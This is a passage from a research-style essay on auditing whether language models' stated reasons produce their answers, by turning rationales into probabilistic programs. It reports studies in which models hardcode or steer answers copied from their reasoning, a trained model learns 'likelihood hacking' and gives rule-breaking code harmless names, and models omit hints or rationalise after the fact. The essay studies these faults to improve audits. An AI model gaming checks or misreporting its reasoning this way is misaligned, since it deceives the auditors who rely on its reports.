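The language model made up the 5% and the 0.7, which aren't in the sentence about Kay. It also made up the 1.3 by which it multiplied another athlete's strength to account for an energy drink. The program may also get the timing of the injury wrong. It checks for earlier injuries with a ready-made function whose name indicates that it also counts the current match. If it does, the injury weakens Kay in the match where it happened, and the win over Avery looks more impressive than the description implies.

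The system can compare candidates at several stages, but in the experiments it did so mainly at the second, where it generated eight descriptions with their graphs, had the language model score them, and kept the best one. It sampled only one parse and then accepted the first program that ran. Nothing checked whether the final code matched the description, and sometimes it didn't. For example, some descriptions made the winner depend on the team's average speed, but the code didn't calculate an average.

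The second stage also makes this system unsuitable for writing rationale programs, because it fills gaps with plausible background knowledge. That is sensible when the goal is to answer the question, but an auditor needs to see where a rationale lacks a premise.

### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon tournaments, which they call the Model Olympics. Each story gives the results of a few matches and is followed by eight questions. Three are about athletes' strength, three are about effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and two are about who would win a new match and by how much. Participants gave five answers to each question so they could show how uncertain they were.

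| Experiment | What readers learned about the sport | Stories | People who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A detailed account of how strength and effort affect results | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Only the names of the relevant factors | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail that another participant had made up | 9 | 20 |

For the third experiment, a separate group of 20 people wrote the new details, such as an injury or a bad night's sleep. The researchers told them to write something that would change their own prediction, then selected nine of the 81 comments, each a single sentence about one athlete.

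The system wrote a separate program for each of ten simulated participants per story. The researchers compared its answers with those the same Llama model gave directly or after a chain of thought. In all three experiments, the programs' average answers generally agreed with people's about as well as two random halves of the participants agreed with each other. Llama's own answers usually matched people's less closely, with or without a chain of thought. The gap was widest in the third experiment. It was also wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, which earlier research had used and Llama may have seen in training. For biathlon, there was little difference between the programs and Llama.

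Llama tended to overreact to upsets. In one canoe story, teams with one athlete usually lost to teams with another but won once. People thought the first athlete was weaker than average, but Llama took the single win as a sign of particular strength and predicted another win. A program with explicit assumptions about strength and effort can treat the same win as a fluke.

Differences in the prompts, and not only explicit inference, could also explain the better fit. The prompts for writing programs included worked examples from the other two sports, with complete programs, while the prompts for answering directly contained only the story and instructions that people saw. Llama is also an old model, and Wong and colleagues say the system still needs to be compared with leading reasoning models. The programs also varied too little. The system's answers barely changed between the first two experiments,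 although people's answers for canoe racing changed noticeably once they had to fill in the details themselves.

The study compared the answers with human judgments. The athletes are invented, so they have no true strengths to serve as a benchmark. The study didn't test faithfulness, meaning whether Llama's chain of thought produced its answers. The system wrote its programs from the stories rather than from that chain of thought, so a difference between a program's answer and Llama's is a difference between two ways of using the same model, not a mismatch between a rationale and its conclusion.

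### One text, many programs

The ten programs per story were meant to represent ten different readers. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, goes further and treats a text as defining a probability distribution over programs. A user describes a problem in ordinary language and supplies some data. A language model writes many programs for it, a computer runs them all, and the final answer is a weighted average:

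P(answer | data, text) = Σ P(program | data, text) × P(answer | data, program)

The weight of each program is proportional to the product of two probabilities:

P(program | data, text) ∝ P(program | text) × P(data | program)

The first is how likely the language model is to write that program. Sampling already accounts for this, because likely programs turn up more often. The second is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability the program gives to the data the user observed, so programs that make the data more probable get more weight.

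In one example, a user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days, thinks there may be "some kind of pattern", and wants to predict the next day. It rained on eight of the days, including the last three. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and gave a chance of rain near 8/22, or 36%. Others gave about 67%, which is what one gets by counting only the days that followed a rainy day, with a uniform prior. There are seven such days in the record, and it rained on five of them, so the estimate is (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 67%.

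A simple average of all the programs gives 57%. The weighted average is 79%, because nearly all the weight goes to one program that makes the weather depend on several earlier days. Someone who had asked for a single program might have got 36% and concluded that a forecast of 67% was far too high, or got a higher figure and concluded that the forecast was too low. Both kinds of program run without errors and are fair readings of the text, but one puts the chance of rain below 50% and the other puts it above. A single translation is therefore weak evidence, because it shows what one reading implies but not how many other readings there are or how much their answers differ.

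Weighting by marginal likelihood makes sense for a problem program, which is supposed to describe the world, but it can introduce a bias for a rationale program. The bridge rationale gives 40% if its two clues are independent and 25% if the permit adds nothing to the record. A program for the second reading might assume that 90% of contractors with a good record file early, whether they finish on time or late. Programs for both readings can match all the figures in the rationale, but the first gives the observed combination of a good record and an early permit a probability of 0.12, and the second gives it 0.216. The second reading would therefore get almost twice the weight, although nothing in the text supports preferring it, so the spread of answers is more informative to an auditor than an average.

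Even the spread leaves out translations that didn't run. In the rain example, 94% ran, but in a harder problem, about the density of gold along a rod, only 192 of 16,384 did. Those few may be simpler than the programs that failed, or alike in some other way. Wong and colleagues' system also discards programs that fail, since it keeps the first one that runs.

Two language models can also turn the same text into quite different programs. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each turn five short verbal theories into sets of 11 equations, 320 times in all, then changed the inputs to these programs and recorded how their outputs responded. If the theories determined the programs, the two models' programs for the same theory should have behaved more alike than programs for different theories. They did so only 47% to 52% of the time,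 about what chance would give. Writing the theory as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose did not solve the problem. Verbal theories leave far more unspecified than a rationale with figures in it, so two translators of the bridge example would probably agree much more often, but an auditor should expect some of this disagreement when the rationale is vaguer.

### Using the programs' answers to train a model

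Programs of this kind can supply training data as well as answer questions. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called Program-based Posterior Training, in which a language model invents a scenario with questions and writes a probabilistic program for it. Running the program gives a distribution over the possible answers, and a second, smaller model learns to reproduce this distribution. The dataset has 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics, with nearly 60,000 questions.

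Answers are on a scale from 0 to 100. If the program gives number k a probability of pₖ, and the model gives the token for that number a probability of qₖ, the training penalty is

−Σ pₖ log qₖ

which is smallest when every qₖ equals pₖ. The training therefore turns the model's token probabilities into estimates of what the program would return.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in this way and compared its answers with people's on sports stories from the Model Olympics. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's answers account for. Without writing or running a program, the trained model reached an R² of 0.775, up from 0.509 and close to the 0.769 of the Model Synthesis Architecture's programs.

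The training also improved calibration on ordinary multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a broad exam, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 to 11 percentage points, while its accuracy hardly changed (60.0% to 61.2%). Training on only the average of each distribution left a gap of 22 points, so including the uncertainty information helped.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training targets are only as good as the programs. Even before training, Llama predicted the programs' answers better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. The researchers treated those answers as correct, so Gemini's larger errors show only that its predictions were further from the programs' answers. They checked some of their programs against those of Wong and colleagues and found close agreement, but language models wrote both sets and may have misread the stories in the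 same way.

This kind of training affects how an auditor should interpret agreement. If a model has learned to predict what such programs return, its answers will tend to match the output of a new program from the same source, whatever reasons it gives. The training rewards only the answer, so it doesn't connect the answer to any rationale the model writes.

### Translators that solve the problem first

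All these systems rely on the language model to describe the problem and on inference to solve it. But current reasoning models can usually solve such problems themselves, and they write at length before producing any code. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines these reasoning traces for *solver-like behaviour*. A trace shows this behaviour when the translator tries out, assigns or rules out values for the unknowns, which is the program's job. Restating the constraints or planning the code doesn't count.

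The study used puzzles and scheduling problems instead of probabilistic questions. Three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote programs for calendar scheduling, planning a day of meetings, logic grid puzzles and stacking blocks. They wrote some in ordinary Python and others in a language where the programmer states the constraints and a solver does the search. Their instructions were to leave the solving to the program. Another language model labelled the traces, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

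Of the 2,000 traces, 85% contained solver-like behaviour, which took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, these passages alone gave a complete answer, so in most cases the translator had solved the problem before it wrote the program. When two traces for the same problem contained different amounts of solving, the programs that followed were about equally likely to be right.

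Most programs still did their own search. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) *inherited* all or part of the answer from the trace. Amonkar and colleagues distinguish three forms of inheritance and illustrate them with a seating puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in three chairs, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in the first chair. Suppose the trace's answer is Ann, Bob, Cy.

| Form | What the program does in the puzzle | Programs | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
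|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in the first chair, then searches for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches under all the rules, but in an order that finds Ann, Bob, Cy first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches under all the rules | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs in Python for meeting-planning problems, so the 9% figure doesn't describe translators in general. When the trace's answer was right, every kind of program was correct at least 93% of the time. Checking only the output therefore can't distinguish a hardcoded answer from a calculated one.

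When the trace's answer was wrong, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer, even though they had searched for it. Some of them may have inherited something from the trace that the labelling missed. In other cases, the model may have misunderstood the problem, solved the wrong version in its trace, and then encoded that version in the program. The program would then have done a real search, but its agreement with the trace wouldn't independently confirm the answer.

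### Why an inherited answer makes an audit agree

In an audit, the translator may not need to solve the problem, because the text usually includes the stated answer. Suppose the vaguer version of the bridge rationale, in which such projects "rarely" finish on time, ends with an answer of 60%. The translator can build this answer into the program in the same three ways.

The crudest way for a translator to build in an answer of 60% is to write `return flip(0.60)`, which anyone reading the code would notice. It could also keep a base rate of 10% and work backwards from 60% to a combined likelihood ratio of 13.5. The third way is the hardest to detect. The translator gives the record a ratio of 3 and the permit a ratio of 2, and gets exactly 60% by reading "rarely" as a base rate of 20%, when 10% would be just as natural.

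Steering did no harm in the puzzles because the program still checked every rule and rejected any seating that broke one. A probabilistic program has no comparable safeguard. It runs with any base rate between 0 and 1, so a number chosen to fit the conclusion looks the same as one chosen in good faith.

In all three cases, the program returns 60% whether or not the reasons support it. A match is equally likely with good or bad reasons, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence that the rationale is valid. An audit with such a translator can never find a mismatch, and a perfect record of agreement might only mean that the translator always copies the conclusion.

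The opposite error can occur if the translator builds in its own answer instead of the stated one. A translator that estimates the chance at 35% may choose numbers that produce that result, and the audit then reports a 25-point mismatch. This only shows that two language models have different estimates for the bridge, and the mismatch doesn't depend on the reasons in the text.

We can't infer from Amonkar and colleagues' 9% how often this happens in audits, because their translators had to solve the constraint problems before they could build the answers into their programs, whereas the text in an audit often ends with the answer. An auditor can test a translator by changing the conclusion from 60% to 30%, leaving the reasons alone, and asking for another program. The new program should match the first, apart from the usual variation between translations.

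### Hiding the values

Telling the translator not to solve the problem helps only partly. Amonkar and colleagues tried two such warnings, each added to the original instruction to leave the solving to the program, and each reduced the solver-like share of the traces by only about a quarter. The number of hardcoded programs GPT-OSS wrote for the meeting task fell from 40 to 0 with one warning and to 1 with the other. But the number of partly fixed programs for the same task rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell only to 7 with the second. The models mostly stopped printing the answer outright, but some still fixed in advance which friend to meet first.

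Hiding the values worked much better. The researchers replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder, such as Person1 or T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The model therefore couldn't work out in advance that, say, two people were both free at 3 o'clock. Solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from an average of 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy didn't fall and may have risen slightly. GPT-OSS improved most on planning meetings in Python, from 66% to 82%, partly because some of its earlier programs had copied wrong answers from its reasoning. Qwen's traces became 54% longer, apparently because it reasoned at length about how the program would handle unusual values it couldn't see.

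The method also works for the bridge. The auditor replaces the figures in the rationale with P1, R1 and R2, removes the conclusion, and asks for a program that takes the figures as inputs:

```
def bridge(P1, R1, R2):
    on_time = flip(P1)
    record  = flip(0.1 * R1 if on_time else 0.1)
    permit  = flip(0.1 * R2 if on_time else 0.1)
    observe(record)
    observe(permit)
    return on_time
```

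Given the inputs 0.10, 3 and 2, the program returns 40%. The translator couldn't have aimed for 60%, since it knew neither the target nor the figures. The auditor can also check that the program responds to its inputs. For example, raising the base rate to 0.30 should raise the answer to 72%, whereas a program with a fixed answer would return the same number.

A placeholder can stand for a vague word such as "rarely", but a person or model still has to give it a value and, like the translator, shouldn't see the conclusion. The wording around the placeholders can also give the answer away. For example, "so the bridge will probably open on time" reveals that the probability should be above 50%, though not by how much.

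Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders only on calendar and meeting problems, where the values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem. This is harder in some rationales, where a translator may need to see a figure to tell, for example, whether it is a percentage or a ratio. Placeholders also don't correct misunderstandings. A translator that misreads the permit as a consequence of the contractor's record will write the wrong program even if all the numbers are hidden.

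### Translators trained to get a high score

Inheritance occurred in models that nobody had specifically trained to write these programs. Training can introduce another problem if the reward depends on a number that the program itself reports. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write probabilistic programs, with a higher reward for programs that gave the observed data a higher probability (the marginal likelihood, which Domke uses as a weight). A program can earn a higher reward by describing the data better, but the model also learned to write programs that reported inflated probabilities without describing the data any better, which the researchers call *likelihood hacking*.

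The definition depends on the rule that if a program describes a real distribution, the probabilities it gives to all possible sets of data must add up to 1. In the original bridge program, the probabilities are 0.12 for a good record with an early permit, 0.12 for the record alone, 0.32 for the permit alone and 0.44 for neither, which add up to 1. A program that breaks this rule can report any score, even a probability above 1.

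Programs that broke the rule appeared by the fifth step of training in both runs. They remained a small minority, but some received enormous rewards, and a few gave the code that broke the rule a harmless-sounding name. Fewer than 1% of the programs from seven language models without this training contained such code, so it was probably rare in Domke's experiments. Even one such program would matter there, though, because a program with a hugely inflated likelihood would get nearly all the weight in the average.

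Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted programming language and proved that every program in it obeys the rule. The restrictions also exclude some legitimate programs. Of 1,163 published statistical models they examined, 62% fitted a practical version of the language with minor changes or none. A simpler check is to confirm that the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1, which is easy when there are few possibilities, as with the bridge. But this check tests only the program's mathematics, not whether the program matches the text. If a translator changes the bridge's base rate to 20% to reach the stated answer, the four probabilities still add up to 1.

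## What a mismatch shows, and what a match does not

Suppose an auditor has hidden the conclusion from the translator, collected several translations of the bridge rationale, and still gets 40% where the language model wrote 60%. To conclude from this mismatch that the model didn't get its answer from the reasons it gave, the auditor would need five premises.

1. The program keeps the content of the rationale.
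2. The rationale is complete, so it includes every reason that affected the answer.
3. The numbers in the rationale mean what the program takes them to mean.
4. A model that used these reasons would reach roughly the answer they imply.
5. The stated answer differs from the implied answer by more than repeated translation and sampling would produce.

Therefore, something other than these reasons produced the stated answer, or at least contributed to it.

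The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. But any of them can be false even when the stated reasons did lead to the answer, so an auditor has to check each one.

### Checking the translation

Cornish and colleagues describe three faults in translators. A translator can silently correct a wrong step, which hides a mismatch. It can turn a correct step into a false statement, which would produce a false mismatch. It can also change what a step means without changing whether it is true. The specialised translators silently corrected wrong steps much more often than they turned correct steps into false statements, so in mathematics a translator seems more likely to hide a mismatch than to create one.

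*LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students with proofs, had similar results. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose in a matrix product. The formal version wouldn't compile with the error, so the system's automatic revisions removed it. Other failures came from vague steps, which the system translated as stronger claims than the student had meant. Such overstatements could produce a false mismatch, and rationales about bridges tend to be vaguer than proofs.

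One check is to have someone who hasn't read the rationale turn the program back into prose, and then compare that prose with the rationale. This would make it easy to spot a base rate of 20% in the program where the rationale has "one in ten". The comparison still takes judgment, and its result is an estimate, because, as *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) points out, no procedure can decide whether one natural-language text supports another.

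The premise that the rationale is complete is harder to defend, because nearly every argument leaves something out. Models even leave out reasons they have just written down. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave reasoning models questions containing hints, and compared their thinking text with the answer text that followed. In 55.4% of cases, the models acknowledged the hint in the thinking text but not in the answer text. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Some answers ran into a length limit, which may have inflated the first figure, but it was still 47.4% with those cases excluded.

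An auditor should therefore use the full trace when it is available. Otherwise, the auditor can ask for several new rationales for the same question and check whether any mentions a further reason, such as the penalty clause. If one does, the argument's conclusion becomes much weaker. Nwadike and colleagues report the objection that many faithfulness tests require a model to mention every cue that influenced it. A rationale can describe some real influences and omit others. If a penalty clause also contributed to the 60%, the base rate, the record and the permit may still have had exactly the effects that the text gives them.

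The program may also misinterpret the numbers. Perhaps the rationale treats a record like this one as tripling the *chance* of finishing on time, and an early permit as doubling it. The chance then goes from 10% to 30% to 60%, which is the stated answer. The wording doesn't support this reading, since it compares how common the record is among on-time and late projects, but people easily confuse the two claims and a language model may too. To check, the auditor can cut the rationale off before its conclusion and ask the model how many of 100 on-time projects, and how many of 100 late ones, have a contractor with this kind of record. Answers of 60 and 20 would support the program's interpretation.

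### Checking the calculation

Even if the program is correct in every detail, the model may have combined the same reasons incorrectly. It may have interpreted the ratios correctly but multiplied the probability by 3 and by 2 instead of multiplying the odds, which also gives 60%. In that case the rationale is faithful but not valid, and the argument's conclusion is false, because the answer came only from the stated reasons and a mistake in combining them.

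How likely this is depends on the model and on whether it wrote the calculation out. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested on invented proteins mostly applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the bridge rationale gives the figures and then the answer, with no calculation in between. Without reasoning, the models in that study changed their estimates too little in response to evidence. That weakness would leave the answer below 40%, so it doesn't explain the bridge case.

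The auditor can test for the slip by giving the model the same three numbers in a problem about something unfamiliar, such as an invented disease with two symptoms. If the model again answers 60%, the slip is a good explanation for its answer about the bridge. A base rate of 20% makes a better test, because multiplying it by 6 gives 120%, so the model can't repeat the mistake and still give a valid probability.

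Finally, the gap may be noise. Suppose the stated answer varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the implied answer varies between translations by the same amount. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the difference has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a gap of 20 points or more would appear by chance about once in 200 comparisons. With standard deviations of 10 points each, it would appear about once in six. The simplest remedy is to average over many attempts and translations.

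Sometimes all the premises hold and the other influence is easy to identify. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies reasoning models under conversational pressure to change their answers. In some cases the reasoning changed too, but in others it still reached the right answer and the model stated a different one. Comparing the reasoning with the answer separates these cases, which a count of changed answers would not do. In the second group, the pressure is the obvious candidate for the "something else" in the argument.

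### Explaining the gap in the bridge example

Several of these possibilities close the 20-point gap exactly.

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate was 20% | 1:4 × 3 × 2 = 6:4 | 60% |
| An unstated factor of 2.25 was at work | 1:9 × 3 × 2 × 2.25 = 13.5:9 | 60% |
| The record had a ratio of 6.75 | 1:9 × 6.75 × 2 = 13.5:9 | 60% |
| The model multiplied the probability, not the odds | 10% × 3 × 2 | 60% |
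| The permit added nothing to the record | 1:9 × 3 = 3:9 | 25% |

The last row addresses the independence assumption, which a critic is likely to attack first, but overlapping clues widen the gap from 20 points to 35. Even if the clues reinforced each other as strongly as the genetic markers did in the DNA case, the bridge would reach only 55%.

The other rows have different consequences for faithfulness. If the model wrote 10% and used 20%, its rationale misreports the base rate. But the wording might just be careless, with "such projects" covering a wider group than the one the model used when it answered. A ratio of 6.75 would mean that the model gave the record far more weight than it stated. The rationale is incomplete if the model used a factor it didn't state, but still faithful if the model only made a mistake in the multiplication.

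All four repairs reach 60%, but they aren't equally good explanations. The slip uses only figures in the text and allows only one answer, while an unstated factor that favours finishing on time could have produced almost any answer above 40%. If the model rounds to the nearest five points and each of the 11 possibilities from 45% to 95% is equally likely, a missing factor would lead to 60% one time in 11. An answer of 60% would then favour the slip by 11 to 1. The missing factor could still be more likely overall if the model almost never confuses odds with probabilities.

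### How much a mismatch should count

The premises are rarely certain, so a mismatch is usually evidence of an unfaithful rationale rather than proof of one. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often mismatches occur with unfaithful rationales than with faithful ones.

Suppose that 30% of a model's rationales are unfaithful, and that mismatches occur in 60% of those and in 20% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 rationales, 300 are unfaithful, of which 180 have a mismatch. The other 700 are faithful, of which 140 have a mismatch. That makes 320 mismatches, 180 of them from unfaithful rationales, or 56%. The same result comes from the odds:

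30:70 × (0.60 / 0.20) = 90:70

A mismatch therefore raises the probability that a rationale is unfaithful from 30% to 56%, which is reason to look more closely but not enough to conclude that it is. If better translation and more repeats halved the false alarms, from 20% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would double to 6 and the probability would rise to 72%. If only 5% of the rationales were unfaithful to begin with, a mismatch with the original ratio of 3 would raise the probability to 14%.

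A second mismatch for the same rationale adds less evidence than the first. If the two were independent, together they would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the probability from 30% to 79%. But a translator that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again, in which case the second mismatch adds almost nothing. A mismatch from a different translator is better evidence, though two language models can misread a phrase in the same way.

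### Estimating the error rates

If ten translators each write a program for the same rationale, an auditor can use the spread of their results to estimate how often translation alone would push a good rationale past the threshold for a mismatch. The spread doesn't reveal mistakes that all ten translators make.

To measure how often the check is wrong, the auditor needs cases with known answers. These are easy to make for validity. The auditor collects rationales whose implied answers are certain, changes the conclusions of half of them, and has the translators work on both sets without knowing which is which. The false alarm rate is the share of unchanged rationales with a reported mismatch, and the miss rate is the share of changed ones without one. Cornish and colleagues used 12,784 altered steps of this kind, 97.8% of which a panel of three language models judged to be invalid. A computer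 then tried to prove or refute each translation.

This method can still miss translations that distort a step without changing whether it is true. Cornish and colleagues give the extreme case of a translator that writes "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one. This translator would pass their test perfectly but preserve none of the content. For probabilities, also changing the base rate, as in the test with placeholders, would expose such a translator.

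Explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful are harder to find, because someone has to know what produced each answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs, mostly by adding them to the prompt. One copy is given the belief that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, each because of its own false belief, so an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only for the first copy.

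They used these pairs to evaluate existing tests of faithfulness, most of which change the input or the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer. A useful test should usually score the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would do so half the time. None of the tests beat guessing on every task with both models. One test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, was right 82% of the time on simple facts with one model and 28% with the other. The models were small, at 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the attempts to give them false beliefs didn't always work, so the tests may be somewhat better than these results suggest. Even so, nobody should assume that a test of faithfulness has low error rates without measuring them.

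Pass-or-fail versions of the tests did much worse than versions that measured how far the answer's probability moved. This is partly because a pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations the same result, and such ties counted as failures. An auditor who records only "mismatch" or "match" also loses the size of the gap, and a 40-point gap should usually count for more than a 15-point one.

The error rates may also differ between kinds of question. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared human labels with a score based on removing reasoning steps, and found that the score failed to detect unfaithful reasoning where the models' answers were wrong. Rates estimated on questions a model gets right may therefore mislead for the questions that most need an audit. Labels can be unreliable too. The documentation for the labelled dataset it used had two label categories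 swapped, and the researchers noticed only because they checked it against the data.

### Why a match shows less

The Paris example is also a problem for rationale programs. "No, because the capital is Berlin" and "No, because the capital is London" both imply "no". A program built from either explanation would match either copy's stated answer, so the match wouldn't show which explanation is faithful.

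A post-hoc rationalisation can match the model's answer exactly, and it is easy to write one with probabilities. If the answer is already fixed at 60%, the stated reasoning can use a base rate of 20% with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2, or a base rate of 50% with a single ratio of 1.5. The program will return 60% for both, and endless other combinations give the same result.

With the invented rates above, 40% of unfaithful rationales and 80% of faithful ones match, so a match lowers the probability that a rationale is unfaithful from 30% to 18%. Halving the false alarms would only bring that figure down to 16%. Detecting more of the unfaithful rationales would make a match more informative. If 90% of them had mismatches, a match would lower the probability to 5%.

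But these rates assume that models make more mistakes when they rationalise. A capable model can do the arithmetic as well in a rationalisation as in real reasoning, in which case matches are equally common in both and provide no evidence either way. Training a model to give reasons that support its answers could have the same effect, by making mismatches rare without necessarily giving the reasons any more influence on the answers.

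There is some evidence that models write reasons after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated, at each step of a trace, how far the model was already committed to its answer. One of its categories covers cases in which the model commits at least two steps before the trace reaches the answer. Another covers steps that barely change the commitment, which suggests that the trace continues after the answer is largely settled. The measure is rough, because it detects when a trace reaches the answer by searching for the text of the correct answer. Early commitment also doesn't prove that the later steps are invented, since a model might reach the answer internally and then write down the steps it used. Either way, the later steps can be valid, and a program built from them would match.

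### Right answers with invalid traces

Most traces are too loosely written for a computer to check every step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a set of artificial school maths problems for which a computer has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. In one problem, the task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh from the relationships between the numbers of manatees, glands and ilea (part of the intestine). Numbers wrap around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

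The checker tests whether each step uses only quantities that the trace has already defined, whether these are the right inputs for the problem, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the requested quantity. This is stricter than testing whether the steps support the conclusion. In the salt marsh problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, and there are also 21 manatees. If a trace adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea, it still gets the right number of organs per manatee, but the checker rejects it for using the wrong input.

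The researchers trained a small, 124-million-parameter model only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on harder problems, with 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that pass the surface checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
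| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The surface checks cover everything a reader could verify without seeing the problem, such as the arithmetic and the order of the definitions. At the hardest level, 384 invalid traces passed these checks and led to the right answer. Nearly all of them used the wrong inputs at some step, and most of the answers were right by coincidence. In 234 traces, the mistake didn't change the value, as with the manatees. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are unusually common in these problems because there are only 23 possible values, and zero is the right answer about 15% of the time.

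A rationale program built from one of these 384 traces would normally match the stated answer, because the trace's arithmetic leads to that answer. The stated answer is also correct, so an auditor who checked only the match and the answer would find nothing wrong. The auditor would need a problem program to see that the steps don't solve the problem.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. Some models learned from swapped traces, in which the right answer follows a trace for an unrelated problem. Others learned from traces in which the words and symbols of the first sentences were randomly shuffled.

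| Traces used in training | Right answers, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it answered 82% of the problems in its training range correctly. It did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace at all, so its traces seem to have contributed nothing. It answered nearly all of the shortest problems correctly and failed on most of the long ones, which suggests that it solved what it could without writing down useful steps. This is close to a test of the argument from mismatch in which the right conclusion is already known. The trace is about another problem,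 so its result would usually differ from the stated answer, and an auditor who concluded from the mismatch that something else had produced the answer would be right.

The shuffled traces had a different effect. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model again never wrote a valid trace, yet at 15 operations it was right three times as often as the model with no trace. The trace helped even though part of its text was unreadable. An invalid trace can therefore be either useless or important to the model, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it is invalid.

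A tidy trace can also mislead. The model trained on valid traces almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of the problems but changed which quantity the question asked for. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of these steps were part of the calculation for the original question. Much of the tidiness seems to have come from the training examples, in which the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain.

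Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. Their models are tiny, and two runs of the same training differed by ten points at the hardest level, so the percentages won't carry over to large models. But the experiments do show that a model can produce a right answer or a valid trace without the other, even when every training example is valid and the model has no incentive to hide anything.

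### Rating whether forecasts follow from their reasons

Forecasts about real events don't come with a complete list of quantities and dependencies. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model to judge the reasoning behind forecasts. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses questions from a prediction market. Every model receives the same news and prices, then gives probabilities with reasons. On a sample of 100 events, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how well the forecast followed from the reasoning. The Brier scores below, where lower is better, come from the full set of 1,367 events.

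| Model | How well forecasts follow from reasoning (1–5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.97 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 3.67 | 0.197 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.58 | 0.188 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.39 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 2.59 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.37 | 0.219 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.14 | 0.208 |

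The models with the lowest ratings are generally among the less accurate, but the relationship is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o forecast about equally well, although their ratings differ by more than a point. Judging by these ratings, GPT-4o makes reasonable forecasts that its reasons don't support very well.

To check the judge, people rated 170 of the reasoning traces without seeing its scores. On this criterion, their ratings differed from the judge's by 0.37 points on average, and on every criterion more than 94% were within one point. If most ratings are 3s and 4s, these figures are only limited evidence of agreement, because two raters who chose between 3 and 4 by tossing a coin would differ by 0.5 on average and always be within one point. The averages can probably separate GPT-5 from Llama 4, but small differences near the top of the table mean little. The judge was also one of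 the models tested, though it scored itself below several competitors.

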